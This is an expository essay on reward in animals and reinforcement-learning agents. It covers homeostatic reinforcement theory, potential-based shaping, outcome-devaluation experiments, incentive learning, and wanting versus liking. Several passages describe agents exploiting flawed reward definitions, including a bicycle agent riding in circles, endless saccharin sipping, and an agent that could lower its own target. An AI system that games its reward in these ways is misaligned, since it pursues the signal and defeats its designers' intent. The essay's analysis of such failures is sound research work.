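An agent that discounts future rewards prefers path A, which goes straight to the set point, to path B, which doubles the deviation on the way. Without discounting, the agent is indifferent between them. Keramati and Gutkin compare the undiscounted case to a hill walk between two fixed places. The net change in height is the same by any route, because any extra climb is cancelled by an extra descent, however long the walker spends on high ground.

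They conclude that animals need to discount future rewards to stay healthy. This could explain why discounting exists, but the argument depends on defining reward as a change in drive. If an animal were instead penalized by the size of its deviation after each step, the penalties would total 60 on path B and zero on path A, even without discounting.

Keramati and Gutkin proved the result for paths that end at the set point. The infinite sum above also covers paths that don't, as long as the deviations stay within some limit. If a path stops early, at time $T$, the total includes a final term of $-\gamma^{T-1}D_T$. This is the same penalty the agent would get for keeping that deviation for ever, so it can't avoid the penalty by dying in a bad state. An agent penalised for its deviation after every step, but not after death, could sometimes reduce its total penalty by dying quickly. This may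 help to explain why the difference in drive performed best of the several definitions of reward that Yoshida, Daikoku and colleagues (2021) compared in *Embodiment Perspective of Reward Definition for Behavioural Homeostasis*.

An agent that learns by trial and error has to survive its early mistakes. Keramati and Gutkin started a simulated agent at a deviation of 30 from its set point, with no knowledge of which actions helped, and let it move one unit up or down on each trial. In a million trials it never went beyond 40. The agent is unlikely to take many wrong steps in a row by chance, and once it turns back, it returns to states where it has already learned that moving further away is punished. But among 100,000 such agents, the furthest reached a deviation of 61. Whether this is safe depends on the lethal limit. If it were 50, at least one agent would have died while learning.

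### Falls in drive and the cost of being away from the set point

An agent rewarded for every fall in drive but not penalized for rises could gain reward by repeatedly depriving itself. Suppose $\gamma=0.9$ and the agent starts at its set point, lets its drive rise to 30 in one step and returns it to 0 in the next. Under Keramati and Gutkin's rule, which penalizes the rise, this trip earns $-30+0.9\times30=-3$, so the agent does better to stay at its set point, which earns 0. Without the penalty, the trip earns 27, and repeating it forever earns $27/(1-0.81)$, or about 142.

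Hull's 1949 postulate covers only the fall in receptor activity. An agent that tried to maximise this fall would starve itself so that eating produced a larger one. This shows that drive reduction alone is a poor description of a goal, though it is no objection to Hull's theory as he stated it, because he didn't suppose that rats maximise anything.

Programmers have made the same mistake. In the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) quotes Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm's 1998 account of training an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but didn't punish it for riding away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, collecting reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal.

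Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a general way to add such encouragement safely. The designer assigns each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and pays the agent an extra reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$:

$$F=\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

These extra rewards also cancel in pairs. Over an infinite path with bounded potentials, their discounted sum is $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on the starting state. Every policy receives the same total bonus, so the bonus can't change which policy is best. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other change, apart from rescaling the original reward, may make a worse policy optimal unless the designer knows more about the environment.

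The fall in drive contains a bonus of exactly this kind. If we set the potential to $-D$, the reward splits into two parts:

$$D_t-D_{t+1}=\underbrace{(D_t-\gamma D_{t+1})}_{\text{shaping}}-\underbrace{(1-\gamma)D_{t+1}}_{\text{standing cost}}$$

A designer could remove the shaping part without changing which policy is best. The standing penalty alone defines the goal, by subtracting a small amount for every step the agent spends away from its set point. On path B, the penalty for the first step is $0.1\times60=6$, which is the whole difference between the totals for A and B.

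The shaping still matters for learning. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that an agent with a shaping reward makes the same updates as an agent that has no shaping reward but starts with the potential added to its value estimates. For a hungry animal, the shaping amounts to an inborn guess that states closer to the set point are better. With it, the animal can learn at once that a step was useful, which it would learn only slowly from the standing penalty alone.

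This partly solves the puzzle de Font-Reaulx described, in which reward has to both supply a teaching signal and serve as the target. Here a single number does both without conflict, because the part that serves mainly as a teaching signal does not affect the target.

### Estimating the effect of food from its taste

Food takes too long to digest for the fall in the body's actual deficit to reinforce the act that obtained it. Keramati and Gutkin suppose that taste and other sensations in the mouth give the animal an estimate, $\hat K_t$, of the effect that an outcome will have on its body. The brain computes the reward from this estimate:

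$$r_t=D(H_t)-D(H_t+\hat K_t)$$

The body itself changes by the true effect, $K_t$. The estimate can be innate or the result of earlier learning.

On this account, saccharin reinforces because its estimated effect is positive, even though it has no nutritional effect. Water delivered by stomach tube does have an effect, but the animal doesn't taste it, so the estimate is zero and McFarland's doves had no reason to peck the key that delivered it. McFarland also found that doves stopped working for water after a certain total amount, whichever route the water took. Keramati and Gutkin's agents did the same. Agents that received half of each portion by tube took as much water as those that received it all by mouth, but they worked more slowly because they estimated that each peck brought half as much.

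An estimate of zero is too low to explain some of the tube experiments. Miller and Kessen's rats learned a maze for milk that went straight into the stomach, and Grove's mice learned to prefer a flavour paired with water in the stomach. The theory could explain these results if sensors in the gut also contributed to the estimate.

The equivalence between reward and stability depends on pairs of drive terms cancelling when rewards are summed, and they fail to cancel when the estimate $\hat K_t$ is wrong. The agent is rewarded as if its drive had fallen to $D(H_t+\hat K_t)$, but it begins the next step at $D(H_t+K_t)$. Any difference between the two remains in the total reward.

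Suppose that drive is the size of an animal's energy deficit, that the deficit is 10, and that the body uses no energy. A sip of saccharin seems to supply 2 units of energy but supplies none. Each sip therefore gives a reward of 2 but leaves the deficit at 10, so with a discount factor of $\gamma=0.9$, the discounted total for an endless series of sips is 20. A portion of real food that supplies 2 units also gives a reward of 2, but the animal is full after five portions, for a discounted total of about 8.2. An agent that maximises this reward will sip saccharin forever, because it stays hungry and each sip remains rewarding.

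Keramati and Gutkin say that the result holds as long as the animal's estimate of a portion's effect is unbiased, but this isn't quite enough when the drive function is curved. If the drive is the square of the deficit, the deficit is 3 and a portion actually reduces it by 1, the correct reward is $9-4=5$. An animal that estimates the reduction as 0 half the time and 2 the other half is right on average, but its rewards are 0 and 8, which average 4.

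### Sodium, lithium and dopamine

Duriez, Bergerot and colleagues (2023), in *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding*, studied agents that learn from experience to estimate how a drink will affect their sodium level. After each drink, the agent moves its estimate part of the way towards the true effect. Sodium makes a good test because lithium chloride tastes much like sodium chloride to a rat but supplies no sodium. Rats short of sodium drink the two about equally, but drink little potassium chloride.

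Simulated agents that chose between sodium and potassium learned the true value of the sodium taste. Agents that chose between sodium and lithium drank both about equally, and their single estimate for the shared taste settled at roughly half the true value. This estimate is an average over the two bottles and doesn't match the value of either, so the agent can't use it to choose the bottle it needs.

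Duriez and colleagues fitted the agents to the rats' drinking choices and then compared the agents' prediction errors with recordings of dopamine in rats. In both the agents and the rats, sodium and lithium produced a response and potassium did not. The response to sodium was also smaller over the last five of ten infusions than over the first five, as the shortage eased. The model can therefore predict how a dopamine response depends on both need and taste. However, the recordings of repeated infusions came from five rats, so the lack of a significant difference between model and data is only weak evidence for the model. The model also assumes from the start that naive rats cannot tell sodium from lithium.

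The team predicts that rats offered only lithium will learn that it is useless and largely stop drinking it. If experience always corrected taste estimates in this way, rats should also give up saccharin, but they keep working for it. Perhaps the estimate for sweetness is mostly innate and hard to revise, but then the theory needs an account of which estimates experience can correct.

### Anticipation and overeating

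Animals often act before they have any deficit, which simple drive reduction can't explain. Keramati and Gutkin modelled an experiment on ethanol, which lowers body temperature. Animals received an ethanol injection each day after a distinctive cue. Their temperature dropped significantly on the first day, but the drop gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day the cue came without ethanol, and their temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm themselves in advance.

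When the cue appears, the animal's temperature is normal, so warming creates a deviation. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agents could either start a warming response at the cue or do nothing, and ethanol followed an hour later. The value of each choice was the discounted sum of falls and rises in drive over the next 24 hours. The agents learned to choose warming because it prevented a larger deviation than it caused. When the ethanol stopped, their temperature rose above normal, as the animals' had.

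An agent can learn this without imagining the coming cold, because it only has to store a higher value for warming up after that cue than for doing nothing. The click of a food dispenser becomes reinforcing because value passes back to it from the food in the same way, an effect Hull never derived from drive reduction.

An animal can also benefit from longer departures from a set point. Yoshida and colleagues give the example of fever in their review. Fever takes body temperature away from its set point but helps to clear an infection and so restores other variables. An observer who measured only temperature would conclude that the animal was failing to regulate itself.

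To model overeating, Keramati and Gutkin added a bonus, $T$, for very palatable food:

$$r_t=D(H_t)-D(H_t+K_t)+T$$

The simulated agents started with a deficit of 50. Agents given ordinary food ate until they reached the set point. Agents given palatable food with the same energy content ate more and settled above it. When both foods were available, agents preferred the palatable one and again settled above the set point.

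For a single variable with a squared drive, the bonus has the same effect as raising the set point by $T/2K$. If each portion supplies 1 unit and the bonus is 4, the agent behaves as if its set point were 2 units higher. An observer might therefore mistake an agent that enjoys palatable food for one that is trying to maintain a higher energy level. Changing the food would help to distinguish them, because richer portions would reduce the apparent shift but leave a real set point unchanged.

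Keramati and Gutkin added the bonus by hand, so their simulation describes overeating more than it explains it. Adding the bonus also means accepting that some reward has nothing to do with falling drive. Other researchers use different parts of the theory to account for disorders. The 2025 review describes a proposal that a distorted drive function causes some of the loss of pleasure in depression, and a model of cocaine addiction that extends the theory beyond a fixed set point.

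### Simulated bodies

In the basic theory, the body doesn't change unless the agent acts. Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues (2021), in *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents*, point out that such an agent could reach its set point once and never act again. They let the body run down continuously and defined reward as the rate at which drive is falling. The main result carries over to continuous time as

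$$V=d+\ln(\gamma)\,J$$

where $V$ is the discounted total of future reward, $d$ is the present drive and $J$ is the discounted total of future drive. Since $\ln(\gamma)$ is negative when $\gamma$ is below 1, a larger $V$ again means a smaller $J$.

Laurencon, Bhargava and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* with an agent in a square field containing two resources, with set points of 1 and 2. The agent could sense its own deviations, but at first it didn't know where the resources were or how its body would respond to them. After 6,000 iterations it was just managing to regulate the first resource. By 8,000 it was also approaching the second set point, and by 14,000 it walked directly to whichever resource it needed.

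Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues (2024) ran a more demanding simulation in *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning*. Their agent was a four-legged animal with eight motorised joints, controlled by a neural network. Its body contained two imaginary nutrients, red and blue, and it lived in a walled field with red and blue balls of food. The reward was 100 times the decrease in squared distance between the agent's nutrient levels and their set point, minus small penalties for poor posture and effort. The agent received no reward for walking or approaching food as such, but it learned to do both.

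After training, the researchers turned off learning and gave the simulated animals food with a fixed mixture of the two nutrients. With most mixtures, an animal couldn't get enough of one nutrient without getting too much of the other. Biologists have found that locusts settle this conflict in three ways, and the simulated animals reproduced all three. The reward function was the same in all three cases, and only the rules of metabolism differed. For example, when their bodies immediately discarded any red nutrient, the animals regulated only the blue.

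The researchers could produce nearly the same pattern without changing the metabolism, by weighting blue deviations up to 16 times as heavily as red ones. So we can't tell from what an animal eats whether its body has no use for surplus red nutrient or its drive gives red deviations little weight.

Some animals also took in far more of the red nutrient than expected when the mixture was rich in it. The balls still came in two colours during these tests, but their contents were now identical. Yoshida and colleagues suggest that animals short of blue nutrient kept collecting blue balls because that had worked in training. If so, the policy followed colour even though the reward depended on nutrients, much as the CoinRun agent kept running to the end of the level after the coin had moved.

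### Goals without a set point

Body temperature fits the theory well because it has a best value, deviations in either direction do harm, and an animal at the right temperature has nothing left to correct. Keramati and Gutkin acknowledge that they have no account of rewards without such a regulatory system, like novelty and social contact.

Knowledge has no obvious level at which more becomes harmful. We could fit it into the formula by placing the set point at complete knowledge, so that drive measures everything the agent doesn't know. But the agent would then have to know how much it doesn't know to compute its reward, and the set point would no longer be a realistic place to stop.

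Agents may seek knowledge only because it helps keep the body stable. *Emergence of Implicit World Models from Mortal Agents* discusses whether exploration and an internal model of the world could emerge in agents that pursue only homeostasis. This explanation is plausible for knowledge about where to find food, but less so for Butler and Harlow's monkeys, which worked for the sight of a toy train. The 2025 review suggests combining homeostatic reward with a separate reward for unexplored states and surprising results. Doing so would mean giving up the claim that all primary reward is a reduction in drive.

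Money is an intermediate case. The review mentions a proposal by Juechems and Summerfield that people set financial targets, which then work like set points. Many people do save this way. But a saver can choose a new target, which nobody can do with their ideal body temperature. An agent rewarded for getting closer to a target could earn that reward by lowering the target, so the theory would also need to explain what keeps the target fixed.

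The set points for another individual's welfare are in that individual's body. Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, tested what it takes for an agent to care about another's set points. In their simplest simulation, one agent chooses at each step whether to eat or to pass food to a partner that can't get any itself. Each agent's energy is either high or low, and high energy has a 10% chance of dropping to low at each step. The simulation ends if either agent's energy stays low for ten steps in a row.

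Agents that responded only to their own drive hardly ever passed food. Letting them observe the partner's energy made no real difference. They began to share only when Yoshida and Man added the partner's drive to their own:

$$D=D_{\text{self}}+0.5\,D_{\text{partner}}$$

Even when agents with this combined drive couldn't see their partner's energy level, they kept both bodies supplied by passing food very often. Agents that could see it passed food mainly when it was low.

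A purely selfish agent would let its partner starve even though this ends the simulation, because under this reward rule, stopping in a given state counts the same as staying there for ever. An agent that has just eaten therefore loses nothing when the simulation ends.

In another experiment, agents had to infer their partner's energy from its expression, using what they had learned about how their own expressions reflected their energy. Expressions were a fixed function of energy, so an agent could improve how its partner looked only by feeding it. If the agent could have changed the expression directly, that would have reduced its estimate of the partner's drive just as well. Saccharin raises the same difficulty, because its sweet taste signals a benefit it doesn't provide.

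The weight of 0.5 also limits how generous the agent can be. If both agents are equally hungry and there is food for only one, eating it reduces the combined drive twice as much as giving it away. The agent would give it away only if the weight were above 1. Some parents sacrifice themselves for their offspring, and Keramati and Gutkin acknowledge that a theory based on the stability of one's own body doesn't cover this. They note that, from an evolutionary perspective, survival may be only a means to reproduction.

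## Habits and goals in animals: experiments that change an outcome's value

Keramati and Gutkin's formula gives the size of a reward when an animal gets it, but does not specify what the animal learns from it. A rat that has learned to press a lever for sugar may have gained only a stronger tendency to press when it sees the lever, as Thorndike thought. Or it may know that pressing brings sugar, and press because it wants sugar now. Both kinds of rat press while sugar stays desirable, but experimenters can tell them apart by changing how much the rat values sugar and checking whether its behaviour changes before it has a chance to relearn.

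### Learning a maze without food

Stimulus-response theorists compared learning to a telephone switchboard that connects incoming signals to outgoing movements. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* describes Edward Tolman's caricature of this view, in which a rat responds ever more "helplessly" to the sights and smells of a maze. Tolman thought a rat learned something more like a map, which it could use once it had a reason to.

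In an early test published in 1929, Hugh Blodgett ran hungry rats once a day through a maze with six choice points. One group found food in the goal box at the end of the maze every day. A second group found none there until the seventh day, and a third none until the third day, though both ate later in their home cages. These two groups' errors hardly fell while the goal box was empty, but dropped steeply the day after they first found food there.

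Tolman and Charles Honzik repeated the experiment in 1930 in a maze with fourteen choice points. Some of their rats found food every day, some never did, and some found it from day 11. According to Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze*, the rats first rewarded on day 11 did as well on day 12 as those rewarded every day, although they had eaten in the goal box only once and the others had eaten there eleven times. Psychologists call this latent learning, because the rats' behaviour did not show it until they had a use for it.

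Hull's followers could reply that the unfed rats had reinforcers too, because the experimenter lifted them out of the maze at the end of each run and they were fed later. If this slightly strengthened the correct turns, Hull's later equation can produce the sudden drop in errors. Suppose a correct turn has a habit strength of 0.50 and the wrong one 0.40, and that the incentive term $K$ is 1 when the goal box is empty. With the other terms set to 1, the correct turn leads by only 0.1, which random fluctuation easily hides. If finding food raises $K$ to 10, the lead becomes 1.0. The rat then makes far fewer errors the next day without having learned anything new about the turns.

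This reply works in principle, but it has two problems. A theorist who says that leaving the maze is a reinforcer ought to show that it strengthens other responses too. And $K$ must again depend on something the rat retains from an earlier run, as it did for Crespi's rats. Hull's anticipatory goal response could supply this, but adding it gives the theory a stand-in for expected food, which is most of what Tolman wanted.

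Rats may also come to avoid dead ends without being given food. Jensen, in *The Effects of Blinds and Frequency in Latent Learning*, found that rats' avoidance of blind alleys they had become satiated with mattered more than how often they had taken a path. Of Jensen's three studies, one was hard to explain by reinforcement and another by a cognitive map. *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps*, a review of 48 introductory textbooks, lists as a persistent error the claim that latent learning experiments proved unequivocally that learning needs no reinforcement. The experiments do show that a rat's performance can be a poor guide to what it has learned.

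### Making the reward repulsive

Outcome devaluation is a better test because it changes the value of an outcome after the animal has finished learning the action:

1. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for sugar pellets.
2. With no lever present, the experimenter lets the rat eat pellets and then gives it an injection that makes it ill. After a few rounds the rat refuses the pellets.
3. The rat gets the lever back, but pressing now delivers nothing.
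4. The experimenter compares its pressing with that of a rat that still likes the pellets.

The illness follows eating, not pressing, so under Thorndike's law it should not change the connection between the lever and pressing. A rat with only that connection should press as before, while a rat that presses in order to get pellets should press less. The experimenter withholds the pellets in step 3 because a repulsive pellet would punish the press that earned it, and the rat could learn to stop pressing without ever having expected a pellet.

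In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981), Adams and Dickinson gave hungry rats one food for pressing a lever and another whether they pressed or not. They then made some rats averse to the earned food and others averse to the free food. The rats averse to the earned food pressed less than the others. Neither illness nor a general dislike of the box can explain the difference, because both groups had been ill and both now disliked a food they had eaten during training. The rats must have remembered which food the lever brought.

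The result is hard to explain with Hull's theory as well as Thorndike's. Only the desirability of one food had changed. The rats were as hungry as before, so their drive was the same, and so was the habit.

### Habits, and the trouble with producing them

More training can remove this sensitivity to the outcome's value. Adams reported in 1982 that devaluation reduced pressing in rats that had earned 100 pellets, but not in rats that had earned 500. The heavily trained rats kept pressing for food they would no longer eat. Psychologists now call an action a habit if it doesn't change with the value of its outcome. They call it goal-directed if it does change with that value and also depends on the animal's knowledge that the action brings the outcome.

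Whether rats form habits depends on the reward schedule and the choices available, as well as the amount of training. Rats form habits more readily when a reward becomes available after an unpredictable interval, so that pressing faster earns little extra, than when every additional press brings the next reward closer. In experiments that Yutaka Kosaki and Dickinson published in 2010, after extensive training, rats with one action became insensitive to devaluation, but rats with two actions that earned different foods did not. Perhaps a rat that regularly chooses between foods has to keep track of which action earns which food.

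Habits have been even harder to produce in people in the laboratory. In 2009 Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues trained hungry volunteers to press buttons for two snacks, then let them eat one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. Volunteers with one day of training pressed less for that snack, while volunteers with three days of training did not. This resembled the rat result, but in 2018 Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported five failed attempts to produce habits in people by overtraining, including two attempts to repeat Tricomi's experiment.

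People do have habits, so the failures to find them are probably due more to the test. A volunteer who knows that a snack has lost its appeal has plenty of time to think before pressing a button. In 2019, Robert Hardwick and colleagues had people practise responding to symbols with particular keys, then changed some of the pairings and restricted the time people had to respond. After four days of practice, people often made the old response when they had to act almost at once, but could avoid it with a little longer. The experiment changed the correct response rather than an outcome's value, so it doesn't replace the devaluation test. But it does suggest that a person can have a habit ready even when their behaviour looks entirely goal-directed.

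Another weakness of the standard test is that it identifies a habit by the absence of an effect, and an animal may fail to respond to devaluation for many reasons. Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, suggest that long training may blur the expected outcome instead of removing it. A rat that once expected a particular sugar pellet might come to expect just "tasty food". Poisoning the sugar pellet would then barely reduce its pressing, although it would still be working for an outcome. They compare this to smelling a meal from the street and feeling hungry without being able to tell what is cooking.

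This alternative is reasonable and testable. If an experimenter makes a rat lose interest in all food, the rat should press less if it expects tasty food in general, but not if it is acting purely from habit. However, changing the rat's appetite introduces another complication.

### Finding out what a drink is worth when thirsty

Anthony Dickinson and his colleagues at Cambridge found that a rat that has learned to press for a drink often does not press less as soon as it stops being thirsty. It should do so if, as Hull assumed, drive acts on behaviour directly.

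Dickinson and Gerard Dawson trained hungry rats to press a lever and pull a chain, one for sugar solution and the other for food pellets. They then made the rats thirsty instead of hungry and tested them without rewards. Sugar solution is much more useful to a thirsty rat than dry pellets, but the rats favoured the action that had earned it only if they had previously consumed both rewards while thirsty. They apparently had to taste sugar solution while thirsty to learn how good it was in that state. Dickinson called this process incentive learning.

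Lopez, Balleine and Dickinson (1992), in *Incentive learning and the motivational control of instrumental performance by thirst*, looked for the same effect when rats merely became less thirsty. Thirty-two rats first drank a flavoured sugar or starch-based solution, half of them while thirsty and half while they had all the water they wanted. All of them then learned to press for it while thirsty. On the test day, half of each group was thirsty and half was not, and no solution came. Their pressing, as a percentage of what it had been in the last training session, was:

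| State when first tasting the solution | State at the test | Pressing |
|---|---|---|
| Thirsty | Thirsty | 53% |
| Not thirsty | Thirsty | 66% |
| Thirsty | Not thirsty | 107% |
| Not thirsty | Not thirsty | 40% |

According to Hull's theory, both groups in the lower half of the table should have slowed down. Only the rats that had already tasted the solution when they weren't thirsty did so. The rats that had never tasted it in that state pressed, if anything, more than the thirsty ones. When the solution came back, both groups that weren't thirsty pressed less than the thirsty rats relative to their own training. Their lack of thirst had therefore made the solution less reinforcing, but the rats that had never tasted it in that state hadn't known this in advance.

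With eight rats in each group, the difference between 40% and 53% is weak evidence, and the reliable comparison was between the bottom row and the other three combined. Lopez and colleagues found stronger evidence in a second experiment, in which 36 rats learned two actions that each earned a different solution. Each rat had tasted one solution while thirsty and the other while not thirsty. When the rats were no longer thirsty, they cut back on the action that earned the solution they had tasted in that state. The box was equally associated with both solutions, so the difference must have come from the rats' knowledge of which action earned which solution.

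Devaluation by illness seems to require the same kind of experience. Bernard Balleine and Dickinson found in 1991 that a single illness after drinking sugar solution did not reduce rats' pressing for it unless the rats tasted it again before the test. Ordinary devaluation experiments use repeated rounds of illness, which unintentionally give the rats this second taste. The essay *Incentive learning vs dead sea salt experiment* retells an example from Dickinson's life. On holiday in Sicily, he ate watermelon one afternoon and was sick that evening from too much wine. The next morning he went looking for watermelon again, and felt nausea only when he got close enough to the stalls to see it. When he put some in his mouth, he gagged.

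Long training also weakens this control. *Motivational control after extended instrumental training* reports that tasting food pellets while well fed made rats press less for them later, but how much less depended on how long they had trained. With enough training, rats keep pressing even after learning that the outcome is no longer worth having.

### A salt cue that becomes attractive at once

Other behaviour can adjust to a new need without such experience. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, tested twelve rats that had never been short of sodium. A metal lever came out of the wall with a sound, and then a tube squirted salt solution, about three times as salty as the sea, into the rat's mouth. A second lever was followed by sugar solution, and a third by nothing. Pressing the levers had no effect. The rats approached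 and nibbled the sugar lever, but they turned away from the salt lever and sometimes flattened themselves against the opposite wall.

After at least 50 such pairings, the experimenters injected the rats with drugs that make the body lose sodium and imitate the hormones of salt deficiency. The next day they presented the levers without delivering any solution. The rats went to the salt lever the first time it appeared, then sniffed, grasped and nibbled it. They pressed it more than ten times as often as on any earlier day. They still ignored the third lever, so they weren't just more excitable. Their interest in the sugar lever did not change.

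Until then, the rats had only ever found strong salt disgusting. When the squirts resumed later that day, they showed pleased facial reactions to the salt forty times as often as on any earlier day. Once their sodium had returned to normal, some of their aversion to the lever came back, although they had not tasted the strong solution again.

The twelve rats had also learned to approach the sugar lever, and Robinson and Berridge acknowledge that this may have helped the rats see a metal lever as attractive. But it can't explain why they changed their behaviour towards one lever and not another. To respond so selectively, a rat must have stored the fact that this lever meant *saltiness* separately from how unpleasant the saltiness had been.

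Rats respond at once to a salt cue in a new bodily state, but need experience before they work appropriately for a drink when thirsty. Dickinson and Balleine (1994), in *Motivational Control of Goal-Directed Action*, hold that needs influence action through two processes. One works through stimuli that the animal associates with an outcome. The other is incentive learning, which sets the value of the outcome the animal is acting to get. The salt cue, a lever, belongs to the first process because it was Pavlovian, meaning that it predicted salt whatever the rat did.

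*Incentive learning vs dead sea salt experiment* offers another explanation, based on how close the outcome is. The salt came as soon as the lever had been out for eight seconds. A rat working for sugar solution has to press, walk to a hatch and push open its flap before it can drink. Perhaps bodily needs can act directly on the expectation of an imminent outcome but not on the expectation of one several steps away.

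There is good evidence that an action's distance from the food matters. In his first study of incentive learning, Balleine noticed that changes in hunger affected lever pressing and flap opening differently. Rats that had trained hungry and then eaten their fill went on pressing the lever but did not go to the food. Rats that had trained well fed and were now hungry pressed slowly but often opened the flap. The smell of food at the flap could explain this, though a later experiment on the effect also found that incentive learning mattered more for steps further from the food. The two explanations are compatible, since cues close to food are usually also the ones most strongly associated with it.

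### Wanting and liking

Kent Berridge explains the salt result by distinguishing "liking" a reward from "wanting" it. In *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (2018), "liking" is the pleasure reaction to a reward when it arrives. He measures it in rats by watching their faces and paws. A pleasant taste makes a rat stick out its tongue and lick its paws, and a nasty one makes it gape and shake its head. "Wanting" is the pull of a reward or its cue, which grabs the animal's attention and draws it in. Berridge uses quotation marks to show that neither has to be conscious. He contrasts this kind of wanting with the ordinary, cognitive kind, in which a person thinks of a goal and expects an action to achieve it.

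The salt experiment separates current wanting from past liking, but not from current liking, because wanting and liking changed together. Most rats made pleased faces at the lever. Evidence that wanting and liking can differ at the same moment comes from manipulating the brain. Berridge and Robinson (1998), in *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, studied rats depleted of dopamine. Such rats will starve beside food, yet their faces still show normal pleasure when someone puts sugar in their mouths.

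Pleasure can also increase without dopamine. The rat's brain has several sites, each about a cubic millimetre, where a tiny dose of an opioid doubles or triples the liking reactions to a sweet taste, which dopamine never does. Just outside such a site, the same opioid makes the rat want food more without liking it more, and sometimes while liking it less. Olds found that electrodes that rats worked to switch on could also make them eat. This may be because the current increased wanting without feeling very good.

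Something similar happens in people. Berridge cites an experiment in which cocaine addicts, under some conditions, worked for infusions of cocaine too weak for them to feel, and chose them over salt water. He thinks addiction causes drug cues to trigger excessive wanting, even in people who no longer enjoy the drug much and don't cognitively want to take it.

On this account, a need such as hunger works mainly by making the rewards that satisfy it more attractive. Rats don't eat more in a place where they have often been hungry, but a cue they have learned to associate with eating while hungry can make them eat even when full.

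If Berridge is right, no single quantity in the animal can be called "reward". Pleasure on receiving something, the wanting its cue triggers and the value a person consciously places on it usually rise and fall together, but a drug or a lesion can change one without the others. The signal that drives learning may be a fourth quantity. In 1998 Berridge and Robinson concluded that dopamine was not needed for learning about rewards. That now looks too strong, since Grove's mice failed to learn a flavour preference when the experimenters silenced their dopamine neurons. Dopamine may well contribute to both learning and wanting, in which case an observer can't tell from its level at any moment which of the two is happening.

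### Learning with and without a model of outcomes

Reinforcement learning has two standard ways to evaluate an action, and they correspond roughly to habits and goal-directed action. A *model-free* method stores a single number for each action and adjusts it after each outcome:

$$Q(a)\leftarrow Q(a)+\alpha\,[\,r-Q(a)\,]$$

A *model-based* method stores what each action leads to and works out the value when it is time to choose:

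$$Q(a)=\sum_o P(o\mid a)\,u(o)$$

Here $P(o\mid a)$ is the probability that action $a$ brings outcome $o$, and $u(o)$ is what that outcome is worth. Suppose pressing brings sugar 90% of the time and sugar is worth 1. Both methods give pressing a value of about 0.9. If sugar then becomes repulsive, with a value of −1, the model-based value drops to −0.9. The stored value is still 0.9, because the rat hasn't pressed since the change. It will fall during the test as presses go unrewarded, to 0.81 after one press if $\alpha=0.1$, but just as fast in a rat that still likes sugar. Adams and Dickinson's comparison between two groups therefore isolates the model-based part.

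The same contrast helps explain latent learning. When a rat with a map of the maze finds food in the goal box, it needs to change only the value of that box. Under the simplest model-free rule, value moves back one choice point per run. After one meal at the end of a fourteen-choice maze, only the last choice would have gained value, and the first would gain none until the fourteenth run. Other versions of the rule credit every choice made on a run, but they would also have credited the many wrong turns the rats had just made into dead ends.

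Using a map can take a lot of computation, though, since fourteen two-way choices give up to 16,384 possible routes. Dayan and Berridge describe a proposal that the brain relies on whichever method is less uncertain. A map makes better use of limited experience, so it should dominate early on. After long training, the stored numbers are accurate but planning is still just as laborious, so habits should take over. This fits the overtrained rats, and it gives some reason to expect that people will form habits less readily in a task that requires little planning.

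The salt lever does not fit a stored number. That number had been falling for 50 trials, and a rat that relied on it would have stayed at the far wall. Robinson and Berridge describe a model that keeps the number but lets the state of the brain alter it, through a factor $\kappa$:

$$\tilde V(s_t)=(r_t+\log\kappa)+\gamma V(s_{t+1})$$

Leaving out the last term, suppose the lever has a learned value of −2. In the rat's usual state $\kappa=1$, so $\log\kappa=0$ and the value stays at −2. If salt deficiency raises $\kappa$ to 20, its natural logarithm is about 3 and the lever's value rises to +1. But the same addition would raise the third lever's value to 3, and the rats ignored that lever. So $\kappa$ must depend on what each lever predicts, and the rat can apply the right $\kappa$ only if it has stored that this lever predicts salt. For this reason Dayan and Berridge count the response to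 the lever as model-based, although psychologists had usually treated Pavlovian learning as model-free.

Incentive learning complicates the model-based account because it shows that goal-directed action also depends on a stored value, attached to the outcome instead of the action. In Lopez's experiment, the rats knew which action brought which solution ($P(o\mid a)$), but their value for the solution, $u(o)$, was out of date because it came from drinking it while thirsty. Reward still contributes to learning here, since a rat finds out how much to want something by consuming it.

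Thorndike's law describes an overtrained rat with a single lever quite well. We can predict its pressing from how often pressing has been rewarded, without knowing what the reward was. For a moderately trained rat, we also need to know which food it expects and how much it currently values that food, and we can't infer either from the strength of a response. Neither description fits the rat at the salt lever. It represented salt and wanted it, but nibbling dry metal had never brought it any salt, so there is no reason to think it was nibbling to get some.

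## Philosophical accounts of how reward relates to desire

Suppose a mother wants her young daughter to flourish. When the girl makes a friend at school, the news presumably sets off a reward signal in her mother's brain. Now suppose the mother must choose between two futures. In one, her daughter does well, but the mother wrongly believes she is miserable. In the other, her daughter is miserable but sends home cheerful, dishonest letters. The letters would set off more reward signals, but most parents would rather their child did well. Any account of how reward relates to desire has to explain this preference.

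### Desire as what the reward system treats as a reward

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the most widely held theory identifies desires with dispositions to act. On this theory, a mother wants her daughter to flourish if she tends to do things that would help her flourish. The philosopher Warren Quinn objected with the case of a man who turns on every radio he comes across, though he gets no pleasure from it and can give no reason for it. He has the disposition, but he doesn't seem to want the radios on. People also have desires they can't act on, such as a mother's desire that yesterday's operation on her daughter went well.

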